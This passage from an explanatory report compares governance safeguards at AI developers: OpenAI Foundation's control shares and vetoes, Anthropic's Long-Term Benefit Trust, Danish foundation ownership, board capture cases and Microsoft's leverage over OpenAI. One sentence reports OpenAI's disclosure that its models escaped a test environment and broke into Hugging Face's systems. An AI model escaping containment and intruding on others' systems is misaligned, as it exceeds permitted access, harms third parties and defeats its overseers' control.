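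The Foundation's control rests on a special class of shares, Class N. As long as the Foundation holds them, its board alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval before it can:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- amend the article of its charter that states its mission;
- agree to a sale of the company or of its material assets;
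- issue more Class N shares;
- create or issue other shares that carry a vote in the election of directors, with exceptions for some Class B shares, such as those used to pay for an acquisition;
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that harms the Class N shares disproportionately.

These vetoes block the main ways to bypass the Foundation's right to appoint directors. They also prevent other shareholders from dropping the mission by themselves, as xAI's shareholders could. They do not cover ordinary business decisions, such as what to sell, how much to charge or how much computing power to buy. The Foundation can influence those decisions only through its choice of directors.

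Other shareholders have some power over the directors too. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) points out that a two-thirds vote of the shareholders can remove a director, although the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. This would be difficult at present because, if every share voted and the Foundation voted its 26% against removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. If new share issues reduced the Foundation's stake to 10%, about 74% of the rest would be enough. The Foundation would still choose the replacement, but directors might become less cautious if they expected to lose their seats for being too cautious.

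The strictest rule applies to decisions about safety and security, where OpenAI Group's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This largely answers the objection about balancing. In the example of the three-month delay, OpenAI's directors could not lawfully count the $500 million in lost sales as a reason to launch.

The rule does not cover every decision that affects safety. Not For Private Gain calls it unfortunate that the rule does not expressly extend to lobbying, so the directors might be free to weigh profits when deciding whether OpenAI should oppose a law on AI testing. It is also unclear whether the safety team's share of the company's computing power is a safety issue or a budget issue, and the directors would be the first to decide.

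The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases its models. It can require extra precautions or stop a release, even if the model meets the company's own standards for launch. Its chair sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, and may observe all the company's board meetings. A document from September 2024 defines the committee's authority more fully, but OpenAI had not published it when Not For Private Gain wrote. The group doubted that part-time directors could supervise thousands of employees without their own full-time staff. However, the company must give the Foundation the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

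All this depends on the Foundation keeping its Class N shares, and the memorandum leaves the decision to give them up to the Foundation's own board. Without them, the Foundation would lose its sole right to appoint directors and its vetoes. It would have to give the attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, but the memorandum does not require the attorney general's consent. The directors would also have to believe that giving up the shares served the mission, but they could sincerely believe this if, for instance, they thought OpenAI would otherwise lose to a less careful competitor. Because the Foundation's directors need no outsider's agreement, OpenAI's main safeguard is easier to remove than Tarn AI's distribution bar would be if Tarn AI had an independent guardian among its members.

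### What the nonprofit gave up and what it received

The table draws on the comparison in a statement by Not For Private Gain, a group that opposed the restructuring. The group still considers it contrary to the mission, but called the outcome a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan.

| | 2019 to October 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power | Manages the business | A minority shareholder's votes | Appoints directors, and has vetoes over safety and major changes |
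| Mission and profit | Mission comes first | Directors balance the two | Only the mission counts on safety and security, and directors balance the two elsewhere |
| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | No special right | No special right |
| Nonprofit's financial share | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly worth $30 billion | About 26%, plus a warrant for more shares |

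The loss of the profit cap is the hardest change to value. Suppose the old caps limited investors and staff to a combined $1 trillion. If OpenAI paid out $500 billion, the nonprofit would receive about $10 billion under the old terms and $130 billion under the new ones. If OpenAI paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would receive $4 trillion under the old terms and $1.3 trillion under the new ones. On these assumptions, the old terms are better for the public once payouts pass about $1.35 trillion. OpenAI has not disclosed the real caps, so outsiders cannot calculate the actual crossover point.

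The exchange therefore made the Foundation much richer if OpenAI is merely very successful, but possibly much poorer if OpenAI is as successful as its founders once imagined. The warrant partly makes up for this by giving the Foundation additional shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, which values OpenAI at about $500 billion, so a tenfold rise would value it at around $5 trillion. OpenAI had not disclosed how many shares the warrant would provide. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the deadline gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed, even though the Foundation's committee is supposed to be able to stop a release.

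The Foundation's stake has grown since then. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a December 2026 New York Times report on the Foundation's latest tax filing. At the end of 2025, the Foundation held $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to another $26.8 billion, for a total of $167 billion. It had started that year with about $14 million. It is now the largest American charity by estimated assets.

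Little of this wealth has reached anyone else. The Foundation awarded about $41 million in grants in 2025, and in March 2026 it pledged at least $1 billion over the following year, or about 0.6% of its $167 billion in wealth. American private foundations, which typically depend on one donor or family, generally have to spend about 5% of their investment assets each year. For the OpenAI Foundation, that would be more than $8 billion. Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the requirement does not apply because the Foundation still qualifies as a public charity. Most of the Foundation's wealth is in shares of a company that has not yet listed, which makes it harder to spend quickly, but the Foundation has also set no date for the $25 billion it has promised.

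A stock market listing would make the shares easier to sell. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026, when it was valued at $852 billion, according to Fortune (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), the company has since delayed the listing to the first half of 2027 and is trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If the Foundation still owned 26% at that valuation, its shares would be worth about $325 billion.

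Issuing $20 billion of new shares at a $1.25 trillion valuation would reduce the Foundation's stake from 26% to about 25.6%. Neither the new shares nor a public listing would by itself affect the Class N shares, whose power to appoint directors does not depend on the size of the Foundation's stake. A listing could still change how the Foundation behaves, because its directors would see every day in the share price how much money a delay had cost.

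### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic separates voting power from profit more sharply, by letting people with no share in its profits choose most of its directors. It set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust for this purpose in 2023. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes the original design, which the three helped draft as the company's outside lawyers. The Trust serves a purpose and has no individual beneficiaries. Its five trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company. They held special Class T shares, which at first elected one of Anthropic's five directors and would later elect three.

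Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies publish before selling shares to the public, in October 2026, and trading began on 19 November. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the offering raised $81.3 billion and that the Trust's single Class T share now elects four of the seven directors. The share carries no right to profits. The Trust can remove the directors it elects, but it cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, and would have to elect directors willing to do so.

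The seven founders jointly hold one Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. Members of the public can buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each, but the founders could outvote all of those shares combined. Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so four founders can settle most shareholder questions if a simple majority decides.

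The Trust is less secure than its four seats suggest. Under the 2023 design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, though the required majority was to grow over time. Morley and colleagues call this power a failsafe against the trustees. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi concludes from the 2026 filing that the founders and employees together can still overrule the Trust. The employees vote on such matters through another special class, Class E.

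According to the prospectus, each founder has more than 240 million Class A shares, counting some stock options, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. Anthropic has therefore separated votes from money for the trustees but not for the founders. Employees fall in between, because Zvi reports that their votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. An employee who has pledged shares has less to gain personally from a higher price, though the chosen charities would gain.

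The founders' power is meant to end eventually. If the company that holds the Class F share has fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins. Anthropic then redeems the Class F and Class E shares for nothing, as International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports. From then on, directors would serve staggered three-year terms, so a hostile shareholder could not replace them all at one meeting. Zvi expects the Trust to run Anthropic at that point, but thinks it is better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety.

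The Trust and the OpenAI Foundation have nearly opposite strengths. The trustees gain nothing when Anthropic's share price rises, so they have no financial reason to favour a launch. But the Trust lacks the money to hire its own experts and relies on an agreement that gives it access to Anthropic's information and resources. Anthropic may refuse some requests, for instance to protect customers' confidential information or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. The OpenAI Foundation could pay for a large staff of independent experts, but most of its wealth depends on the company it supervises. Its appointees must ignore shareholders' interests on safety and security issues, whereas NDTV Profit describes Anthropic's directors as having the usual duty to balance those interests against others.

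Neither structure limits what investors can earn. Anthropic does not expect to pay a dividend "in the foreseeable future", according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, but this is a business decision that its directors can change. Investors can still profit by selling their shares.

### Danish foundation-owned companies

Both designs are new, and nobody knows how they will work over several decades. Foundations have controlled large Danish companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug-maker Novo Nordisk, for much longer. A Danish foundation of this kind has no owners or members. Its founder gives up the assets permanently, its board follows the purposes in its articles, and it needs a public authority's approval to change those purposes.

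The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of Novo Nordisk's shares through a holding company but has about 77% of the votes. The Foundation's unlisted A shares each carry ten times as many votes as the B shares that the public can buy. At that ratio, a foundation that held only A shares could keep a majority of the votes with just over 9% of all the shares. The company can therefore raise a lot of money from investors before the Foundation risks losing control. The Foundation uses its dividends to fund research and other grants.

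The Danish foundation's articles also forbid it to sell the A shares. OpenAI's Foundation, by contrast, may give up its Class N shares whenever its board thinks this would serve the mission. The Danish rule could leave a foundation stuck with a failing company, but a bidder has little reason to try to persuade the directors of a foundation that has no power to sell.

In *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004), Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange did at least as well as others in share returns, accounting profits and market value. Economists might expect such companies to perform badly, since nobody at the top gets rich by running them well. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen and three colleagues found that Danish foundation-owned companies also survived longer, borrowed less and replaced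 their managers less often.

These results are evidence that a company can succeed without profit-seeking owners, but weaker evidence that foundation ownership causes success. Founders are more likely to leave a thriving company to a foundation than a struggling one, and a company that nobody can buy is less likely to disappear in a merger. Low borrowing may also be easier for a brewer that can fund its growth from profits than for an AI developer. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The studies measured profits and survival, so they cannot show whether a foundation would make a company more careful with a dangerous product.

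Novo Nordisk's foundation has used its votes to change the company's board. In October 2025, after the company had lost ground to Eli Lilly in weight-loss medicines, the foundation and the board disagreed about how quickly to replace directors. The chairman and six other directors announced they would leave, and in November shareholders elected the foundation's own chairman, Lars Rebien Sørensen, to lead the board. The foundation acted for commercial reasons, but it could have used the same votes to insist on caution.

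The change also brought the foundation and the company closer together, which may be a drawback. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2021) found that companies owned by Danish foundations performed better when there was more distance between the foundation's board and the company's management, for example when fewer people served on both. A foundation's directors can judge a company more independently if they do not also run it. When OpenAI's new structure took effect, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and the memorandum with California requires only one more director to serve solely on the Foundation's board.

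## How members and directors can be captured

The OpenAI Foundation chooses the directors of OpenAI's business, but nobody outside the Foundation chooses the Foundation's own directors. Every nonprofit has a group like this at the top, either a board or a body of members, and the people in it decide how to interpret the articles. A new majority can replace the chief executive, sign an exclusive deal with a commercial partner or drop a line of safety research without amending the articles.

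### Packing, screening and shrinking a membership

Where members elect the directors, an outsider can try to gain control by recruiting a majority of the voters. Suppose a nonprofit called Oakmere AI opens its membership to anyone who pays £20 a year, and 300 of its 1,000 members usually vote. A company could put its own candidates on the board by paying the subscriptions of 301 employees and friends, who would outvote the 300 regulars. This would cost £6,020. To pass a special resolution against the same 300 voters, the company would need 900 recruits, at a cost of £18,000. Both sums are trivial compared with the value of a successful AI developer.

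Founders can make new members wait a year before they vote, or require existing members to propose them, as the RAC did. More often they let the directors approve applications. This keeps out a hostile group, but it also lets directors who face a difficult vote reject their critics and admit their friends. British directors must use each power for the purpose it was given. A court might therefore undo admissions made only to win a vote, but somebody would have to sue and prove the motive.

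Other founders avoid the problem by making the directors the only members, as the Optimum Population Trust does. Nobody can then take over by signing up many new members, but no separate group can correct the board. This also gives a board majority more power. Under the British government's template articles, directors cannot vote a colleague off the board, but members can, by a simple majority. If seven directors are the only members, four of them can hold a general meeting and dismiss the other three.

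### How Nominet's members removed their directors

Nominet is a nonprofit guarantee company that runs the register of internet addresses ending in .uk. Its members include registrars, the businesses that sell those addresses to the public. By 2021 some members thought the company had strayed too far from its original job by expanding into security, radio spectrum and other unrelated fields, according to Domain Name Wire's *Vote to shakeup Nominet passes* (2021).

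The company's objects probably allowed this expansion. An undated version of Nominet's *Articles of Association*, which may differ from the one in force in 2021, allows the company to run almost any kind of register, promote online security, and sell consultancy in any field where it has expertise.

Simon Blackler, who ran the web-hosting company Krystal, led a campaign for a general meeting. The campaigners proposed one resolution to remove five directors, including the chairman, Mark Wood, and another to appoint two named replacements. In *Update from the Board on proposed resolution*, Wood (2021) told members that the board had "unequivocal advice" that the second resolution was invalid, so only the first went to a vote.

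Nominet's members removed four directors on 22 March 2021. The motion had targeted five, but the chief executive left the board before the meeting. The vote was 2,432,105 to 2,179,477, or 52.74% in favour (Civica Election Services, *Report of Voting*, 2021). Nominet had only 2,564 members, of whom 53.5% took part, but each member's votes depend on how many .uk addresses it manages. No member could hold more than 3% of the total, and a handful of larger registrars seem to have swung the result (Murphy, *Motion to fire five Nominet directors passes in tight vote*, 2021).

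A member at the 3% cap would have had at least 138,000 votes, and the margin was small enough that any such member on the winning side could have defeated the resolution by switching sides. But the campaign also won by number of members, 740 to 632, so its win did not depend on the extra votes of large businesses.

The undated articles require 90% of the votes to change Nominet's objects or its ban on paying members. The campaign had far less support than that, but it needed only a simple majority to change the people in charge.

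Whether the members captured Nominet or rescued it depends partly on what they wanted. They complained publicly that the company had neglected its purpose, and Wood admitted that the board had not listened to them well enough, according to TechRadar's *Nominet CEO finally ousted after months of wrangling*. But registrars are also Nominet's customers, so they benefit if it charges them less, whether or not this helps the people who use .uk addresses, most of whom have no vote. Nominet's *2021 Non-Executive Director Election Results* (2021) records that members elected Blackler to the board in November, but this is as consistent with a takeover as with a rescue.

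On this evidence, the vote looks more like a rescue than a capture, because the campaigners made their case openly and the members did not vote themselves any money. But the same 52.74% could have removed a board that was defending the mission against registrars who wanted cheaper addresses, since the power to dismiss directors helps whoever has the votes.

The members' power was also incomplete. They could not vote on replacements in March, so one of the remaining directors became acting chairman. Nominet also kept two of the four dismissed directors in their executive jobs. Under the undated articles, the board can fill vacant seats until the next annual meeting. In a thoroughly captured company, the surviving directors could use those months to appoint people similar to those dismissed.

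Nominet does have good protection against mass recruitment. A recruit who manages no .uk addresses adds little to the vote, and according to Nominet's *EGM*, the company calculated everyone's voting rights on 1 February, seven weeks before the meeting. An AI developer could copy the early cut-off date but should be wary of weighting votes. If Oakmere gave members votes according to how much they used its models, its largest commercial customers could control it.

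### What members owe a charity: *Lehtimäki v Cooper*

Shareholders can generally vote for whatever suits them. If members of a charity could do the same, a bidder might offer them jobs or favours in return for their votes. In a case about the Children's Investment Fund Foundation (CIFF), a charitable guarantee company that helps children in developing countries, the English courts considered what members owe the charity.

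Sir Christopher Hohn and Jamie Cooper founded CIFF in 2002, while they were married. It came to hold more than $4 billion, mostly from companies Hohn operated. According to Warshaw, a lawyer at the firm CMS, their marriage broke up in 2011 and running the charity together became difficult. In 2015 they agreed that Cooper would resign as a member and trustee. In return, CIFF would grant $360 million to Big Win Philanthropy, a new charity she had founded.

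Because the grant was connected with a director's departure, company law required the members to approve it, and charity law required the Charity Commission's approval too. Two of CIFF's three members, Hohn and Cooper, had a conflict of interest, which left the third, Marko Lehtimäki, to vote alone on a grant worth nearly 9% of the charity's assets.

The Commission authorised the trustees to seek a court's approval, and they surrendered their decision on the grant to the judge. Lehtimäki did not surrender his, and did not make clear how he would vote. In 2017 the High Court found that the grant was in CIFF's best interests. It accepted that a reasonable person in Lehtimäki's position might disagree, but ordered him to vote for the grant. The Court of Appeal cancelled the order in 2018. It held that Lehtimäki owed the charity a duty but had not threatened to break it, because he had said he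 would do what he thought best for the charity's purposes.

The UK Supreme Court restored the order in *Lehtimäki and others v Cooper* (2020). It held that Lehtimäki was a fiduciary when he voted as a member, so he owed single-minded loyalty and could not use his vote for his own ends. Lady Arden, who gave the judgment on this point, compared a charitable company to a trustee because it must apply its assets only to charitable purposes. Warshaw explains that the member owes this duty to the charity's purposes, not to the company itself.

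Such a duty might put people off joining a charity if it required them to investigate every proposal before voting. Lady Arden answered that legislation and the charity's constitution shape the duty. Someone who pays a small subscription to a wildlife charity and votes once a year could therefore owe much less than one of CIFF's three members.

The justices disagreed about why a court could tell Lehtimäki how to vote. Courts normally leave a fiduciary's decision alone unless it is improper or unreasonable. Lord Briggs and two other justices thought the High Court had settled the matter by deciding that the grant was in CIFF's best interests. In their view, anyone who disagreed could appeal, but a member who voted against the grant would plainly breach their fiduciary duty.

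Lady Arden thought the duty depended on what the member honestly believed, so Lehtimäki had not threatened to breach it. She was willing to intervene only because the case was exceptional, since the founders' quarrel endangered the charity's existence. She objected that under Lord Briggs's approach, members would automatically breach their duty if they rejected something a court had approved at the trustees' request, even if circumstances had changed by the time they voted. Lord Reed agreed with the order but expressed doubts.

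If Oakmere were a charity, a member who voted to sell its models because the bidder had promised him a job would be in breach of duty. A member who honestly believed the bidder would do more than Oakmere for AI safety would probably not be in breach, unless a court had already decided otherwise. This limits the ruling's value against capture, since a patient bidder will try to persuade members before offering them personal benefits.

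The court accepted that some votes may concern a member personally and not the charity, but later courts will have to decide which votes those are, and how much the duty demands of members in a charity with thousands of them. The reasoning depends on the company being a charity, so it does not clearly apply to Nominet or to a developer like the fictional Tarn AI. The trustees of CIFF also took the case to court themselves, which trustees already won over by a commercial partner would have little reason to do.

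CIFF's difficulty also came from having so few members. With nine members, the same conflict of interest would have left seven to vote.

### Boards that elect their own successors

Where directors choose their own successors, a small group can determine the board's membership for years. After OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed and reinstated Sam Altman in November 2023, its only directors were Adam D'Angelo, Larry Summers and Bret Taylor. In 2024 OpenAI announced three new directors and Altman's return to the board. If those three decided by simple majority, two votes were enough to fill four of the seven seats. By autumn 2026 the board had eleven directors, nine of whom had joined or rejoined in 2024 or later.

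A board of three that needs to grow can properly choose its own new directors. But directors tend to choose people whose judgment they trust, often because it resembles their own. A board may therefore continue for decades to pick successors who share its outlook, whether it is devoted to its mission or has come to see a commercial partner's interests as its own.

Term limits do not help much by themselves. If a captured board chooses its own successors, a six-year limit will remove every current director within six years, but the board will have picked all the replacements. A limit helps when somebody else has a say in who replaces them. Under Nominet's undated articles, the board may appoint up to four outside directors, but each must leave at the next annual meeting unless the members vote to keep them, and must then stand for re-election by the members about every three years. The members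 directly elect another four directors. The board fills the remaining seats, also up to four, with executives who serve terms of up to three years.

The power to remove directors matters as much as the power to appoint them. If a self-electing board goes wrong, nobody else inside the nonprofit can dismiss it. When a nonprofit owns a company, the company's board should be easier to control, because the nonprofit can dismiss its directors. At OpenAI, however, most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would have to dismiss themselves.

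### The same people on OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eight directors of the OpenAI Foundation. All but Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, also sat on the board of OpenAI Group, the company the Foundation controls. In July 2026 the Foundation announced that David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY, would join both boards. In September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), to its own board only.

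| | Foundation directors | Also on the company's board | On the Foundation's board only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2026 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| After Vélez and Vince joined | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| After Christiano joined | 11 | 9 | 2 |

These totals assume that nobody left in between, and they match the count that critics published in October 2026 in *OpenAI Report Card*.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gave OpenAI a year from the restructuring to have at least one "current" director, besides the committee's chair, serving only on the Foundation's board, as Christiano does. OpenAI said a second director would "transition" to that role, which suggests that somebody would leave the company's board. Instead, it added Christiano and left all nine shared directors in place. If one of the nine had moved, eight of ten directors would have sat on both boards, rather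 than nine of eleven. *OpenAI Report Card*, which is critical of OpenAI, accepts that the appointment met the requirement about seven weeks before the deadline, but calls it the bare minimum.

OpenAI says the overlap between the two boards helps its mission and its commercial success advance together and avoids "fragmented governance". A nonprofit board that met separately might learn of the company's plans too late to influence them, or give instructions that conflicted with those of the company's board. Directors who attend both sets of meetings hear about a new model while the company is still deciding what to do with it, and can choose one strategy for both organisations without negotiating.

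The main argument against sharing directors is that the two boards sometimes have different duties. The Foundation's directors must serve the mission, while the company's directors must also weigh shareholders' interests, except on safety and security. Suppose Kolter's committee asks for 50 full-time researchers to check OpenAI's models and the company offers ten. The Foundation's board has the final say, but nine of the eleven people deciding would also be directors of the company that had to pay. Kolter and Christiano, the other two, would need four of those nine to win the vote.

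The argument about information is weaker than it looks, because Kolter and Christiano can observe the company's board without having a vote there. Under the memorandum, Kolter also receives the papers that the company's directors regularly get. OpenAI could give every Foundation director the same access and still separate the boards. The argument for a single strategy is better, since two boards that constantly disagreed could paralyse the company. But a nonprofit that supervises a company must be able to refuse its plans occasionally, and people find it hard to refuse a plan they have already approved as directors of the company.

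Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested delays to model releases twice, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls this encouraging, but found no public evidence that the Foundation had any dedicated staff to oversee the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". If his fellow directors share that view, the overlap between the boards may matter less than their belief that supervising safety is mainly the company's job.

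These questions became more urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had known about the earlier warning signs. The group wants OpenAI to disclose what the company told the committee and how directors who sit on both boards handle their two sets of duties.

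Christiano brings expertise and some independence to OpenAI's nonprofit board. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, later founded a nonprofit research centre, and advises the US government on AI. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low. He added that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that he owned no OpenAI shares.

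Some readers still doubted whether he would criticise the company in public, partly because he had signed its standard non-disparagement agreement when he left in 2021. Others thought reasoning with a powerful institution from the inside was a reasonable use of his time. His appointment will be easier to judge once the committee has to make a decision that costs OpenAI a lot of money.

### Safeguards on appointment

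Staggered terms protect a board from a sudden takeover. If Oakmere has nine directors and members elect three each year, a group that wins every election will have three seats after the first annual meeting and a majority only after the second. The year in between gives donors and journalists time to notice. But staggering won't help if members can dismiss several directors at once at an extraordinary meeting, as Nominet's members did, and British founders cannot remove that power simply by excluding it in the articles. Staggering also doesn't stop a self-electing board from changing gradually.

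Independent appointers protect better against slow change. Oakmere could let a university, a consumer charity, a scientific academy and a human rights group each choose one of its seven directors. A commercial partner would then need to win over at least one of these bodies to gain a majority of the board, even if it already influenced the other three seats. A single outside body with four appointments would be easier to capture. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, elects four of the company's seven directors, but its trustees choose their own successors, so a self-electing group still chooses most of the board. Outside bodies can also lose interest, so the articles should specify who fills a seat if the appointing body doesn't.

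Conflict rules cover directors who stand to gain from a particular decision. Under Nominet's undated articles, a director with an interest in a deal with the company normally does not count towards the vote or the quorum, the minimum number who must take part. The chairman settles most arguments about who has a conflict. OpenAI's memorandum also requires conflict policies, and most of the company's directors must be independent, though its board decides who qualifies. Not For Private Gain points out that Vélez and Vince both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training in their duties, which the company's compliance chief helps to provide.

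A strict conflict rule works only if enough people remain to make the decision. If OpenAI's nine shared directors had to stand aside whenever the Foundation's interests differed from the company's, Kolter and Christiano would decide alone, much as Lehtimäki did at CIFF. Under a quorum of four, like Nominet's, those two could not decide anything. A nonprofit that expects frequent conflicts with its own company therefore needs several directors who serve only the nonprofit.

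Members who have duties but no financial interest are the best protection against a windfall like the one for which the RAC's members gave up their rescue business. Oakmere could appoint nine members from different institutions and bar them from holding shares in its suppliers, customers or likely bidders. If Oakmere were a charity, they would owe the duty that the Supreme Court recognised in 2020. Otherwise, the founders could write into the articles a duty to vote in ways that further Oakmere's objects, although it is less certain how a court would enforce it.

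But such members may not pay much attention. More than half of Nominet's members voted in 2021, but many of them ran businesses that depended on .uk addresses. At LV=, where the sale would have given each member £100, only 15% voted. Oakmere might have to pay its nine members a modest fee to read the accounts and come to meetings, and somebody other than the board should set the fee.

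## How funders, computing suppliers and staff gain leverage

Oakmere AI would still have to pay for its computers even if it chose its nine members perfectly. A developer with no shares to sell must rely on gifts, grants, loans, sales or donated computing, and anyone who provides these can threaten to stop. The threat is serious if the developer depends heavily on that provider and would need a long time to replace it.

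### What each kind of funding brings with it

Nonprofit AI developers raise far less than the industry's large companies. Ai2, which publishes the OLMo models, had about 200 staff in March 2026. According to the technology news site GeekWire, its commitments included a five-year project worth $152 million, or about $30 million a year, backed by the US National Science Foundation and the chip-maker Nvidia. Two governments have promised LawZero up to $300 million. Anthropic's stock market listing raised $81.3 billion, 271 times the maximum promised to LawZero.

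An unrestricted gift leaves a developer the most freedom once the money has arrived, but a donor who gives annually can reconsider each year. A funder that pays project by project can steer research without a vote on the board. Ai2's main backer is the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation created on the instructions of Ai2's founder, Paul Allen. People familiar with the matter told GeekWire (*Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers*) that the fund was replacing its general annual support with funding for projects that Ai2 proposes. They expected the fund to favour practical applications over new open models.

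Companies often tie grants to their own interests. Bishop (2026) reports in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* that in November 2026 Google gave Ai2 about $5 million and another $1.8 million in cloud credits to develop NeuralGCM, a Google weather model, into a tool for projecting climate change. The tool will be open source and Ai2 plans to release the training code, so the public benefits too. Still, Google chose the model, and Ai2's climate researchers will spend their time on it instead of another model.

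Lenders have no vote, but they can require a developer to pledge its assets as collateral and seize them if it defaults. They also prefer borrowers with income. OpenAI arranged a $4.4 billion credit facility with a group of banks in 2024, when it had revenue of about $3.5 billion and had just raised $6.6 billion from investors. A nonprofit with one unproven model could not expect similar terms.

Selling access to models gives a developer more independence, provided it has many customers. If one customer brings in half the income, that customer can ask for favours much as a donor can. Sales income also comes late, because the developer must first fund a model good enough to sell.

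Donated computing is the hardest kind of support to replace. Unlike cash, Google's cloud credits only buy computing from Google. A developer that builds its software around one supplier's machines may need months to switch to another.

### OpenAI's donors and its supplier

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it announced that its funders had committed $1 billion, though it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the first few years. By its own later account, the nonprofit received about $130.5 million in donations in total. OpenAI's ambitions grew much faster than its donations, but the shortfall does not prove that any donor broke a promise, since nobody expected OpenAI to need the whole sum quickly.

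Elon Musk gave OpenAI's nonprofit $38 million, about 29% of everything it received. He also wanted control of the for-profit company the founders were planning, but the other founders refused, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Altman, whom Musk was suing, testified that the founders thought no single person should control artificial general intelligence. Musk left the board in 2018.

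OpenAI's founders had resisted their biggest donor but still needed money. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI's new for-profit subsidiary, more than seven times what donors had given the nonprofit. It added $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, as Quartz (2026) reports. Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power.

The UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), later investigated whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) lists Microsoft's few formal rights. Microsoft could veto some matters to protect its investment but could not appoint directors to the nonprofit or the subsidiary. Earlier agreements had let it appoint one director to the nonprofit's board, but it never did.

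Microsoft's position as supplier gave it much more power than those rights. The CMA found that Microsoft could put significant pressure on OpenAI through its supply of computing, and that this had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with businesses that used other clouds. OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence over it, but in 2024 it changed its account and gave examples of Microsoft using its leverage. By then OpenAI was negotiating with Microsoft over its restructuring, which gave it a reason to complain, but the CMA also relied on both companies' internal documents. It concluded that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" but could not decide OpenAI's commercial policy.

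### Five days in November 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had six directors. Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for the company, while Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo did not. The board formally had complete control of the business, and no investor or employee could outvote it.

On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Altman as chief executive and director, and removed Brockman from the board. Its public explanation was that Altman had not been "consistently candid". Microsoft learned of the decision less than an hour before the announcement.

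On Sunday evening Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to lead a new AI laboratory. The next day a large majority of OpenAI's staff signed a petition threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. On Tuesday morning Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, publicly confirmed that the company would hire any of them who wanted to join. That evening OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner and McCauley agreed to resign, and D'Angelo stayed on the board with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

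The directors had the legal right to refuse. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for a committee of the new board and found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, according to OpenAI's summary. It also found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and that the directors had acted hastily, without hearing his side or warning key stakeholders. Gerut (2024) reports in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* that the review also found they had not realised that dismissing him would destabilise the company. These findings suited the new directors, who owed their seats to the settlement, but it is hard to dispute that the old board failed to foresee the instability.

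If OpenAI's old board had refused to reinstate Altman, it might have kept full control of a company with few employees left. Most of the researchers would have gone on building the same technology at Microsoft, where no nonprofit had a say. The directors could therefore have believed that reinstating Altman better served the mission, whatever they thought of him.

### How large a part Microsoft played

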